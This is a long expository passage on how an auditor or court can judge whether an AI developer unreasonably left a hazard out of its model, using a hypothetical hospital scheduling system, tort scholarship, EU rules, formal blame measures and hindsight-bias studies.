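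Their main example is software that reads images of tumours. The developers trained and tested it on evenly lit images. A hospital then uses an image taken with a bright light in the room, and the software wrongly classifies a tumour as unlikely to be cancer. The doctor relies on the result, and the patient dies. The developers were responsible for handling the lighting if they had defined the software's input as "images", but the hospital was responsible if the definition was "evenly lit images".

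Suppose the patient's estate sues the doctor, who argues that nothing about the software suggested that lighting mattered. Selbst and colleagues think the doctor may well be right. But they want the court to examine the definition before relying on it, because the developers may have chosen it to save money or increase sales, or may not have thought about lighting. The court could consider, for instance, whether it would be cheaper for hospitals to take better photographs or for developers to handle every kind of light. Selbst and colleagues accept that this examination will not always change the outcome, because the problem may have been unforeseeable to everyone. They also suggest that errors in AI systems may be common enough for a court to treat an error as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted that particular one.

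An auditor would list lighting as a relevant variable whether the definition says "evenly lit images" or just "images". The first wording suggests that the developers knew lighting mattered, so the auditor should check whether they told the hospital. With the second, it is more likely that nobody considered it. The theatre developer similarly defined its input as each evening's records and its output as a proposed order, which left out everything that happens to a patient after approval. The developer can't use its own definition to prove that what happened on Wednesday was unforeseeable.

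Abungu goes further, arguing that unpredictability should not excuse developers from liability, because it is partly their own doing. Developers choose complex neural networks because they perform better than simpler models that people can understand, and they choose to let AI agents act without supervision.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that unpredictability is a property of the technology, not a choice, to which Abungu replies that using a technology with known risks is itself a choice. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret, which Abungu regards as a late attempt to fix a problem they created. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu answers, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

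The argument is strongest where a simpler design would have worked. A hospital could rank patients with a points system that any surgeon can check, so a developer that uses a neural network instead should be able to explain what patients gain from it. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose language model, because no simple and transparent model can do the same tasks. The realistic choice is then often whether to release the model for a particular use, and with what limits.

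### Broad categories at the duty stage

Abungu would change the law at the duty stage, because a judge can end a case there before a jury considers what the developer did. States differ widely in how they decide whether a duty exists. Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the later stages. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty unless there is a strong reason of policy or principle against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

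Abungu gives an example similar to the theatre system. A hospital's AI agent assigns operating rooms and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. Under the New York approach, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and that hospital's data, and the judge might dismiss the case. Abungu would have courts treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as one broad category of foreseeable harm. The family's case would then go to a jury, and the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

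Critics might say that this would unsettle the law or discourage useful products. Abungu answers that it would apply only to personal injury claims against developers of highly autonomous agents, and that careful developers would keep their defence. The theatre system might not qualify, because a coordinator approves its lists. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a deeper objection. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm produces no extra care, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, and that developers might respond with more transparent designs.

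The proposal changes little for an auditor. The painkiller and the worsening patient both fall within Abungu's category, but only one was a reasonable omission, and the auditor still has to determine which at the breach stage.

### Harm that nobody could predict

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Weil doubts that negligence can deal with these cases, because a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

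Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company's duty ranges from giving a warning to keeping a drug off the market. Similarly, one of the judges in *Bolton v Stone* said that a cricket club should not play on a ground if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. A court also does not have to understand every step inside a neural network. Ramakrishnan points out that in ordinary car cases, courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and overall accident rates.

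Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

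This reply is convincing where the developer knew how little it had tested, because that fact was available on the cut-off date and a reasonable developer would have limited the release accordingly. It is less convincing where careful testing gave no sign of trouble. A jury may well find no negligence in that case, leaving the injured person with nothing, which is the result Weil wants to avoid.

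Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would let a jury find a breach without further proof of what the developer did wrong if a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The rule would spare claimants the cost of technical experts, who are scarce and often have ties to the industry. An auditor would need more evidence, because the malfunction alone does not show whether the developer overlooked a variable or included it and chose a poor safeguard.

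### The incentive not to look

A developer is usually the only party that can test a system thoroughly before release, but its test results may later be used against it. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the people best able to foresee harm from AI therefore have the least incentive to look for it. Users can't make up for this, because they tend to assume that a system that sounds human also reasons like one. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow in the background of most of its wolf photographs. A user who saw only correct answers would have no reason to suspect this, but a developer could discover it by testing the classifier on photographs of wolves without snow.

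Ramakrishnan explains how liability adds to the problem. A company that investigates a risk can use the investigation as evidence of reasonable care, but its files may also help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proving that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

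Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that the product caused harm would cost the company even more. Market pressure has a similar effect on makers of other dangerous products, but regulators often require those makers to test. Some commercial incentives do favor disclosure, since large AI companies publish system cards and risk reports that describe some of their models' dangers. Still, an auditor can't assume that a developer with a short list of risks searched thoroughly.

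Rane proposes a duty to investigate, backed by legal presumptions that a developer can rebut. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative range of real uses. It could also release data and code that others can check, and review any new use of a model approved for a different purpose.

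Putting the burden on the party with the information is sensible, but parts of the proposal go too far. Nobody can describe everything a general-purpose model might do, and publishing all the test data could help attackers. The second presumption would also count against the theatre system from the start, regardless of how many patients die under lists that people draw up by hand.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone after failing to investigate or to hire independent investigators. For catastrophes, the penalty could also apply to a developer that skipped a concrete precaution used by a comparable company, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm. But Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits cannot remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and that regulators must require investigation in advance.

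An auditor can reduce the advantage a developer gains from ignorance by applying the words "should have known" literally. If the theatre developer would have learned about the risk of patients worsening by talking to a nurse for an hour, it can't use ignorance as an excuse for leaving that risk out of its hazard register.

### Product liability and European law

People injured by AI systems often sue under product liability as well as negligence. In the United States, a claimant who alleges a defective design usually has to show either that the product was less safe than consumers expect or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and that product liability does not cover a model its developer uses only internally. Product liability also concentrates on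 the finished product rather than the procedures behind it, so a careless hazard analysis that happened to lead to a safe design would create no liability. Negligence is therefore the better model for an audit of omissions, because it examines how the developer worked.

The European Union has no common negligence rule for AI. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so each country applies its own law on fault. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use.

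The directive normally gives the maker a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the previous directive as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge, a stricter standard than what the industry usually knew. The theatre developer could probably use the defence for the painkiller but not for the worsening patient. It is harder to tell whether the defence would cover surgeons inflating urgency codes. One surgeon had seen this happen at another hospital in 2019, but a court might decide that unpublished experience was not accessible.

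Under the EU's AI Act, failing to identify a risk can be unlawful before anyone is hurt. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical and employment uses, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

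A surgeon who enters a false urgency code to get a patient treated sooner fits this definition well. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The theatre developer would not have to fix a hospital's staffing, but it might have to warn the hospital that tired coordinators miss errors. The wording does not settle how specifically a provider must foresee behaviour, since "staff will try to influence the ranking" and "surgeons will inflate codes within a few weeks" both describe foreseeable human behaviour.

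Under the Act of 2024, most of these high-risk duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An auditor should check which timetable governed the system on its cut-off date. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

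### What courts have decided about AI injuries

Courts have so far decided very little about what an AI developer should have foreseen. In the most important early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Florida recognises a duty when someone's conduct creates a general, foreseeable zone of risk, so the mother did not have to show that the company could have predicted the exact conversation. The case settled in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

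In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict about a fatal crash in Florida in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla, although Rane writes that it found Tesla's argument unconvincing. It still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The verdict suggests that a jury can blame a user for misusing a system and still hold the developer responsible for a design that allowed the misuse.

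Developers will also find it hard to blame the AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still present evidence on foreseeability and causation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about refunds.

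Several lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and a killing were still pending in mid-2026. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. In one of the suits, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o before a competitor's model. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. If the case reaches trial, the jury may have to consider which situations those tests covered and which they left out.

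## Measuring blame by what the developer should have known

Courts hold a developer to what it should have known as well as what it knew, but juries have no formula for the difference. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes one. It defines a degree of responsibility, which measures how far an outcome depended on an act, and a degree of blame, which also takes account of what the person who acted knew.

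### Degree of responsibility

If an act did not cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it did, the degree is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must switch before any single vote matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

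The theatre system can produce the same pattern. Under the developer's equation P = max(R, M), either a ranking error or a missing record entry is enough to place a patient too low. If both occur, the placement depends on either one only after the other is removed, so each has responsibility 1/2.

Halpern has since called this definition naive. One alternative is 1/2ᵏ, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election only 1/32. Another gives some variables more weight than others.

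A cause's degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy has responsibility 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If it also includes whose rock hit, she can have responsibility 1. Leaving out a variable can therefore distort the responsibility assigned to causes that the developer did include.

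### Degree of blame and the doctor

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts and how the world works. To drop that assumption, Chockler and Halpern use the agent's epistemic state, which is the set of situations the agent considers possible before acting, with a probability for each. A situation consists of a causal model and a setting of its background conditions. The degree of blame is the expected responsibility:

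blame = Σ (probability of the situation × responsibility of the act in that situation).

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

The doctor whose drug killed a patient with high blood pressure had considered no causal model in which the drug caused death. His blame is therefore 0 relative to what he believed, although his treatment has responsibility 1 for the death. A lawyer might argue that the medical literature describes the danger, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high relative to what he would have believed if he had.

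Reading the literature would have corrected the doctor's causal model, and measuring this patient's blood pressure would have shown him whether it was high. Suppose one in five of his patients has high blood pressure and the drug kills every patient who does. His blame would be 0.2 if he had read the literature but measured nothing, and 1 if he had also taken the measurement.

The third epistemic state is the doctor's after the death, when he is more likely to suspect the drug and is therefore more to blame. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated all three states as relevant. An auditor should not use the third, because it includes hindsight.

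### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose the theatre system correctly ranks an urgent patient on Monday for an operation on Thursday. The act is deploying the system, and the outcome is that the patient dies because the operation came too late. The developer's model has no variable for whether the record behind the ranking is still up to date. In every situation the developer considered, a correctly ranked patient stays in the right place, so the developer's blame for this death is 0.

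The auditor's reference model adds a variable with three values. The probabilities are invented and cover every reason a record might be out of date, not only a patient getting worse.

| Record behind the ranking | Probability | Responsibility of deployment for the death | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date, but somebody checks in time | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
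| Out of date, and nobody checks | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

Relative to the reference model, the developer's blame is 0.03.

The last row assumes that the patient dies but would have lived under the hospital's old method, in which a surgeon reviewed a paper list every morning. If only one in ten such patients died, the blame would be 0.003. If the surgeon would have missed the change too, the death would depend on the deployment only if one other thing were different, namely that the surgeon was more careful. In a simple model, responsibility then falls to 1/2 and blame to 0.015.

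### What the calculation settles

The developer and the auditor can agree that blame is 0 under the developer's model and 0.03 under the reference model, which leaves only the question of which epistemic state to use. Halpern's definition works with either, and he leaves it to the lawyer to persuade the court which is appropriate.

Neither the actual developer's epistemic state nor the reasonable developer's includes the painkiller that masks a symptom, so blame for leaving it out is 0 relative to both, however many patients the omission harmed.

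Auditors have good reason not to judge blame by the developer's beliefs alone, since a developer with an empty hazard model would then have no blame for anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the examples of a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. In both cases they would replace the person's own probabilities with more suitable ones, and their definition works with any probabilities.

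### Who builds the second epistemic state?

The definitions do not say who should decide what the developer ought to have believed. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure part of this, by scoring how quickly and reliably a company could have established a fact. For a search that takes time T and gives a wrong answer with probability ε, the score is

(1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ),

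where τ is a reference time that suits the context. The company counts as knowing the fact if its best available search scores above a threshold, which depends on what is at stake.

Suppose the theatre developer wants to know whether anyone has told it that departments grade urgency differently. It could search its files and find the surgeon's comment in the March draft in six minutes, using a method that is wrong 10% of the time. With a reference time of one hour, the score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the draft were on paper in a storeroom and took nine hours to find, the score would be 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer counts as having known in the first case but not in the second.

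Timing the search for an answer could help settle arguments about facts buried in a company's own files. It is less useful for omissions, because somebody must first think of the question, and nobody at the theatre developer had thought to ask about worsening patients. Somebody also has to choose the reference time and the threshold.

### How much blame is too much?

The blame of 0.03 is for the death of one patient. If 100 such patients pass through the system independently, the chance that at least one dies this way is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same decision to deploy therefore carries a blame of about 0.95 for "at least one death". A limit on acceptable blame means little until the auditor has specified the outcome and the number of people exposed.

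Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and the other things the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the alternatives and their costs. Let δ be how much likelier the bad outcome is under the chosen act than under an alternative, or 0 if it is no likelier. Let c be the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if it costs no more. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

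δ × (N − c) / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. The modeller chooses N, and a larger N gives cost less weight.

Suppose that an alert about worsening patients would have cut the chance of death from 0.03 to 0.005, at an extra cost of 10 units. The reduction, δ, is 0.025, so blameworthiness is 0.0225 if N is 100 and 0.0125 if N is 20. As in Learned Hand's test, the expense of a precaution reduces the developer's blame for omitting it, but the formula sets no threshold between careful and careless.

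The overall figure is the highest across all the alternatives. The developer therefore can't lower it by pointing out that the old paper list killed more patients, because the comparison with the alert still counts.

The developer might instead say that if it had stayed out of the market, a rival would have sold the hospital a system with the same gap. δ is then 0 relative to not selling. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to such results. If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, nobody changes the chance of death, so by this measure nobody would be responsible. Beckers therefore also holds people responsible if they caused the outcome and could have lowered their chance of causing it without raising the chance that it would happen. That seems right for the rival-seller excuse, though Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion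 than blame.

### When the models have different variables

When a developer omits a variable, its model and the reference model have different variables. Some formal accounts do not allow for this within one epistemic state. Beckers assumes for simplicity that all the causal models an agent considers have the same variables, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do the same "for ease of exposition". Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame does not require the models to have the same variables.

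The assumption is harmless if the auditor calculates blame once for each epistemic state, because the models within each state can still share their variables. It causes problems when one state has to combine different views, as it would if two of the developer's five engineers had thought about out-of-date records and the other three had not.

To fix this, the auditor can simply include the variable in every model but give it no effect in the models of the three engineers who never thought of it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a related technique, a special background variable whose value determines which model is true. If the auditor gives each engineer's view equal weight, and the two who thought of the variable agree with the reference model, the team's blame is 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.012.

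The repair gives the right arithmetic but no longer distinguishes an engineer who never thought of out-of-date records from one who considered them and wrongly decided that they did not matter. The auditor has to record that distinction in the notes, with the drafts and minutes that support it.

### Agents who are unaware of a variable

Logicians and economists have developed models that distinguish dismissing a possibility from never considering it. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses a logic in which a statement can be true, false or neither in the situations an agent imagines. The statement "a record can go out of date before the operation" is false for an engineer who has dismissed the idea, and neither true nor false for one who has never considered it.

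They follow the philosopher Peels in holding that both kinds of ignorance can fully excuse someone morally. In Peels's example, a father gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has poisoned. He is blameless if he had no reason to suspect it. But if he had heard on the news that somebody was poisoning chocolate nearby, and saw that the bar was open, he is partly to blame even though he did not know. The surgeon's comment in March was a similar warning about urgency grades. This logic can represent whether the developer considered a possibility, but not whether it should have, which is what matters when nobody has given a warning.

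"Unaware" can also mean not attending to something, lacking the concepts to think of it, or being unable to process it, meanings that Fritz and Lederman (2016) distinguish in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. The theatre engineers surely knew that sick people can get worse, but they were not attending to it. Their inattention is a weaker excuse than lacking the concept would be.

A developer may hope that experience will reveal whatever it has missed. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, March 2026) studies when this happens. The paper's agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, chooses the action that looks best, observes the result and revises its beliefs. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed snakes for the money. They do, many of the snakes escape, and the number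 of cobras rises. None of his models could produce that result, so he has to adopt a new one. Surgeons who inflate urgency codes could surprise the theatre developer in much the same way.

In their other example, a tribe prays every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen the belief contradicted. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, and the theatre developer could be in one too. If its monitoring counts only ranking errors, missing records and overrides, it will log the patient who got worse on Wednesday as correctly ranked. Years of such logs would not show that leaving out the variable was reasonable.

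Agents also differ in whether they suspect that something is missing. The agent in *Causal Persuasion* (2026) does not even consider that there are variables it has not observed. It expands its model when new data are compatible with it, and discards the model when they are not. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that knows its list may be incomplete. For each action, this agent estimates a probability ξ of a surprise and gives a value v* to learning something unforeseen. The action is then worth

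ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value if there is no surprise).

A reasonable developer is more like this second agent, and might start with a small trial to look for causes it cannot yet name. Halpern and colleagues do not explain how to choose ξ or v*. An auditor might roughly estimate ξ from how many variables search teams working separately seem to have missed.

Once somebody points out a missing variable, it needs a probability. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024) uses reverse Bayesianism, a rule that keeps the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose the developer thought that a ranking error would harm 2% of urgent patients, a missing record would harm 1%, and the other 97% would be safe. If out-of-date records are then added as a hazard that harms 3%, the old figures shrink to 1.94%, 0.97% and 94.09%, and a ranking error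 is still twice as likely as a missing record.

The rule would work equally well if the new figure were 0.1% or 30%, so an auditor cannot use it to derive the 0.03 in the hospital example. In a 2019 draft, Chakravarty and colleagues get definite probabilities by also assuming that the outcomes of different activities are independent. An auditor would do better to look for evidence from before the cut-off date, such as the hospital's own figures on how often patients got worse while waiting.

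Chakravarty and colleagues also argue that negligence has an advantage over strict liability when people are unaware of a danger. When a court sets a standard of care for a newly discovered danger, other firms learn something about how likely the harm is. If a court ruled that theatre systems need an alert for worsening patients, the next developer could hardly claim that a reasonable developer would have had no variable for them.

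## Deciding whether an omission was unreasonable

A formal definition of blame shows how much depends on what a developer should have believed, but people still have to decide what that was. An auditor has to decide this separately for each missing variable and explain each decision well enough for the developer to dispute it. The following procedure combines methods from safety engineering, rules from negligence law and findings from psychology. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

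1. Fix the cut-off date, the losses and the scope.
2. Build the reference list, using STPA, HAZOP, separate expert panels and incident reports.
3. Compare the list with the developer's model as it stood on the cut-off date.
4. Test each missing variable for discoverability, consequence and cost.
5. Record a verdict, with the evidence for it and the date of each document.

A developer may make several decisions to deploy, and each has its own cut-off date. The theatre developer approved its launch on 1 June and had received a complaint about a worsening patient by 9 July, so the complaint can't count against the launch. But if the developer installed the same system in a second hospital in October, still without an alert, the auditor would judge that decision by what the developer knew in October.

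### Three tests for a missing variable

A variable passes the discoverability test if ordinary methods or sources could have revealed it by the cut-off date. Ordinary methods include an established hazard analysis, conversations with people who do the work, and a search of incident reports and research on similar systems. Somebody could have discovered almost anything, so the auditor should write down who would have asked whom, about what, and how long it would have taken. For the patient who gets worse on Wednesday, the developer could have spent an hour with a ward nurse, talking through what happens between approval and operation.

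If the developer disputes the route, the auditor can test it by giving six fresh teams a description of the system as it was on 1 June and two days to list causes. If five of the teams name worsening patients, the developer has little basis for the dispute. If only one does, finding the variable depended mainly on luck. The auditor should ask the teams afterwards whether they had heard about the accident.

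An omission passes the consequence test if including the variable would have changed the deployment decision or a safeguard. The auditor has to name the change, such as an alert, a later launch or a warning in the hospital's manual. Some real omissions fail this test. For example, a developer may have left out the risk that the laboratory resends an old batch of results, but listing it would have changed nothing if the software already discards duplicates.

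Small omissions can matter together even if none matters alone. Similarly, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, assesses acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and highly recommends adding up the separate risks. Suppose the theatre developer had promised to delay the launch if the hazard affected more than 5% of urgent patients. Its model gives 3.8%, and six missing causes would each add 0.3 percentage points. None would have delayed the launch alone, but together they raise the figure to 5.6%. The auditor should run the consequence test on the whole set as well as on each variable.

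A variable passes the cost test if the cost of finding it, modelling it and building the safeguard was proportionate to the harm that including it would probably have prevented. The test applies Learned Hand's comparison of burden and expected harm to one entry in a hazard model. An omission is unreasonable only if the variable passes all three tests.

### What an alert would have cost

Suppose the hospital has 500 urgent patients a year, each waiting three days. About 3% get worse after approval, so 15 patients a year end up too low on the list. An alert would reach the coordinator in time for five in six of them, or 12.5 a year on average. If one in ten of those patients would otherwise have died or suffered lasting injury, the alert prevents 1.25 such losses a year. If each loss is valued at $1 million, the alert is worth $1.25 million a year.

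As for the costs, the developer spends $2,000 on talking to nurses and analysing what they say, and $150,000 on building the alert. Coordinators spend $50,000 worth of time a year responding to it. The first year's total is $202,000, about a sixth of the benefit. All these figures are invented, and in a real audit the one in ten would probably be the least certain. The auditor can calculate the rate below which the alert would stop being worthwhile, here about one in 62, and a developer disputing the result would have to defend a lower rate.

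Safeguards can also do harm. If the extra alerts distracted coordinators enough to cause one more serious loss every two years, the cost would rise by $500,000 a year. The alert would still be worth having, but by a much smaller margin.

An auditor who counts only the search that would have succeeded can underestimate the cost of avoiding an omission. If the painkiller that masks a symptom causes one serious loss a year, a $500,000 study of it might have prevented $1 million of harm. But on 1 June nobody had a reason to choose that drug from the 400 that the hospital's patients take, and studying all of them would have cost $200 million. The nurse's hour is not an underestimate, because a developer would have asked about the whole process and not about one suspected cause.

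It also helps if the people judging the omission estimate each figure separately. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025) reports five experiments on how people judge whether conduct was unreasonable, and lists the "primacy of probability of harm" among its key findings. People who give a single overall judgment may therefore pay too little attention to what a precaution costs.

### Ranking the evidence of discoverability

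The table lists the evidence in rough order of strength. Evidence is stronger when the developer would have needed less imagination to think of the omitted variable. Every item must predate the cut-off.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | Somebody told the developer | A vague remark can look specific after an accident |
| Earlier incident with a similar system | The cause is real and has already done harm | Investigators may have named the wrong cause, or never published |
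| Published finding | Anyone who looked could have read it | It may belong to a field the developer had no reason to follow |
| Standard or prompt list | Specialists thought developers should consider it | The prompt may be too broad to point to the variable |
| Another developer's document | A competitor had thought of it | The competitor may have had better information |

The order is only a starting point. A mandatory prompt that names the exact cause is better evidence than an engineer's remark that "timing could be an issue". The last row can only count against a developer, because after *The T.J. Hooper* a developer can't rely on every competitor having left the variable out.

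The system's design can also be evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, and use a causal graph of the people and systems involved to divide responsibility among them. For an omission, the most useful evidence in the design is a safeguard that matches no entry in the hazard model. If the theatre software contains an unfinished function for reopening approved lists, somebody had probably thought about why a list might need reopening.

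### Prompt lists and the problem of padding

UL 4600 is the clearest example of a list that can settle whether a developer could have discovered a missing variable. Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, published it in April 2020. It requires the developer of a self-driving vehicle to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), each requirement comes with a set of prompts graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, describes them as "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

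A developer of self-driving vehicles can hardly say that nobody could have thought of a cause listed in the prompts, but a cause missing from them may still have been easy to discover. ANSI, the US national standards institute, describes the prompt lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The theatre developer has no such list for its own product, although Koopman mentions that a standard for infusion pumps serves a similar purpose.

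Conformity with UL 4600 does not settle whether an omission was reasonable. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means for the vehicle. An independent assessor must check the case. However, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor can be an employee and mainly audits completeness and traceability. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case, so an outside auditor would need the safety case itself.

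Long lists can encourage padding. A developer that fears a finding of "omitted" can copy every prompt into its register, add "human error" and "unexpected inputs", and claim to have covered everything. Koopman answers complaints about the standard's length by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and the guide confirms that a developer may leave out topics that do not apply. That helps honest developers, but it doesn't stop others from padding their registers.

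The better protection against padding is to give no credit for an entry by itself. The auditor can require each entry to lead to a test, an estimate, a safeguard or a written reason for doing nothing. If a list has 600 entries, the auditor could check a random sample of 40 to see fairly quickly whether anyone had used them. An entry as broad as "human error" should count only if documents written before the cut-off date show that the developer had considered the specific mistake. Padding the list then gains the developer nothing and makes real entries harder for its engineers to find.

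### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Even with good evidence, people who know that a patient died tend to overestimate how foreseeable the death was. This hindsight bias can distort the discoverability and cost tests in particular, since both depend on how likely a harm seemed beforehand.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford students. One group heard a city committee discuss whether to hire an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when ice or debris could lodge under it and cause a flood. The other groups heard practically the same evidence in a trial, where the city had not hired anyone and a bakery owner was suing over flood damage. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so Kamin and Rachlinski told all the students to favour the precaution only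 if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

In the committee version, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the trial version, 15 of 26 (58%) thought the city should have done so. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

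The students decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would, and a trial may lead people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. But the students in the trial groups also estimated a higher chance of a flood, which suggests that hindsight affected their view of the facts.

Professional training doesn't remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) with 84 German judges. Judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often than judges who read the same case without the outcome. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked whether some harm in general was foreseeable, although the researchers suspect that the groups understood the question differently.

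In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) studied a task closer to a technical audit. They asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong, each written in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Bigus and Georgiou cite other studies in which hindsight bias grew with the severity of the harm, so an auditor should expect the most distortion in fatal cases.

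An auditor also cannot rely on reviewers' intentions to ignore the outcome. In experiments on medical decisions and gambles, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well. Those who were asked said they should not consider outcomes, but they did so anyway.

### How well the safeguards work

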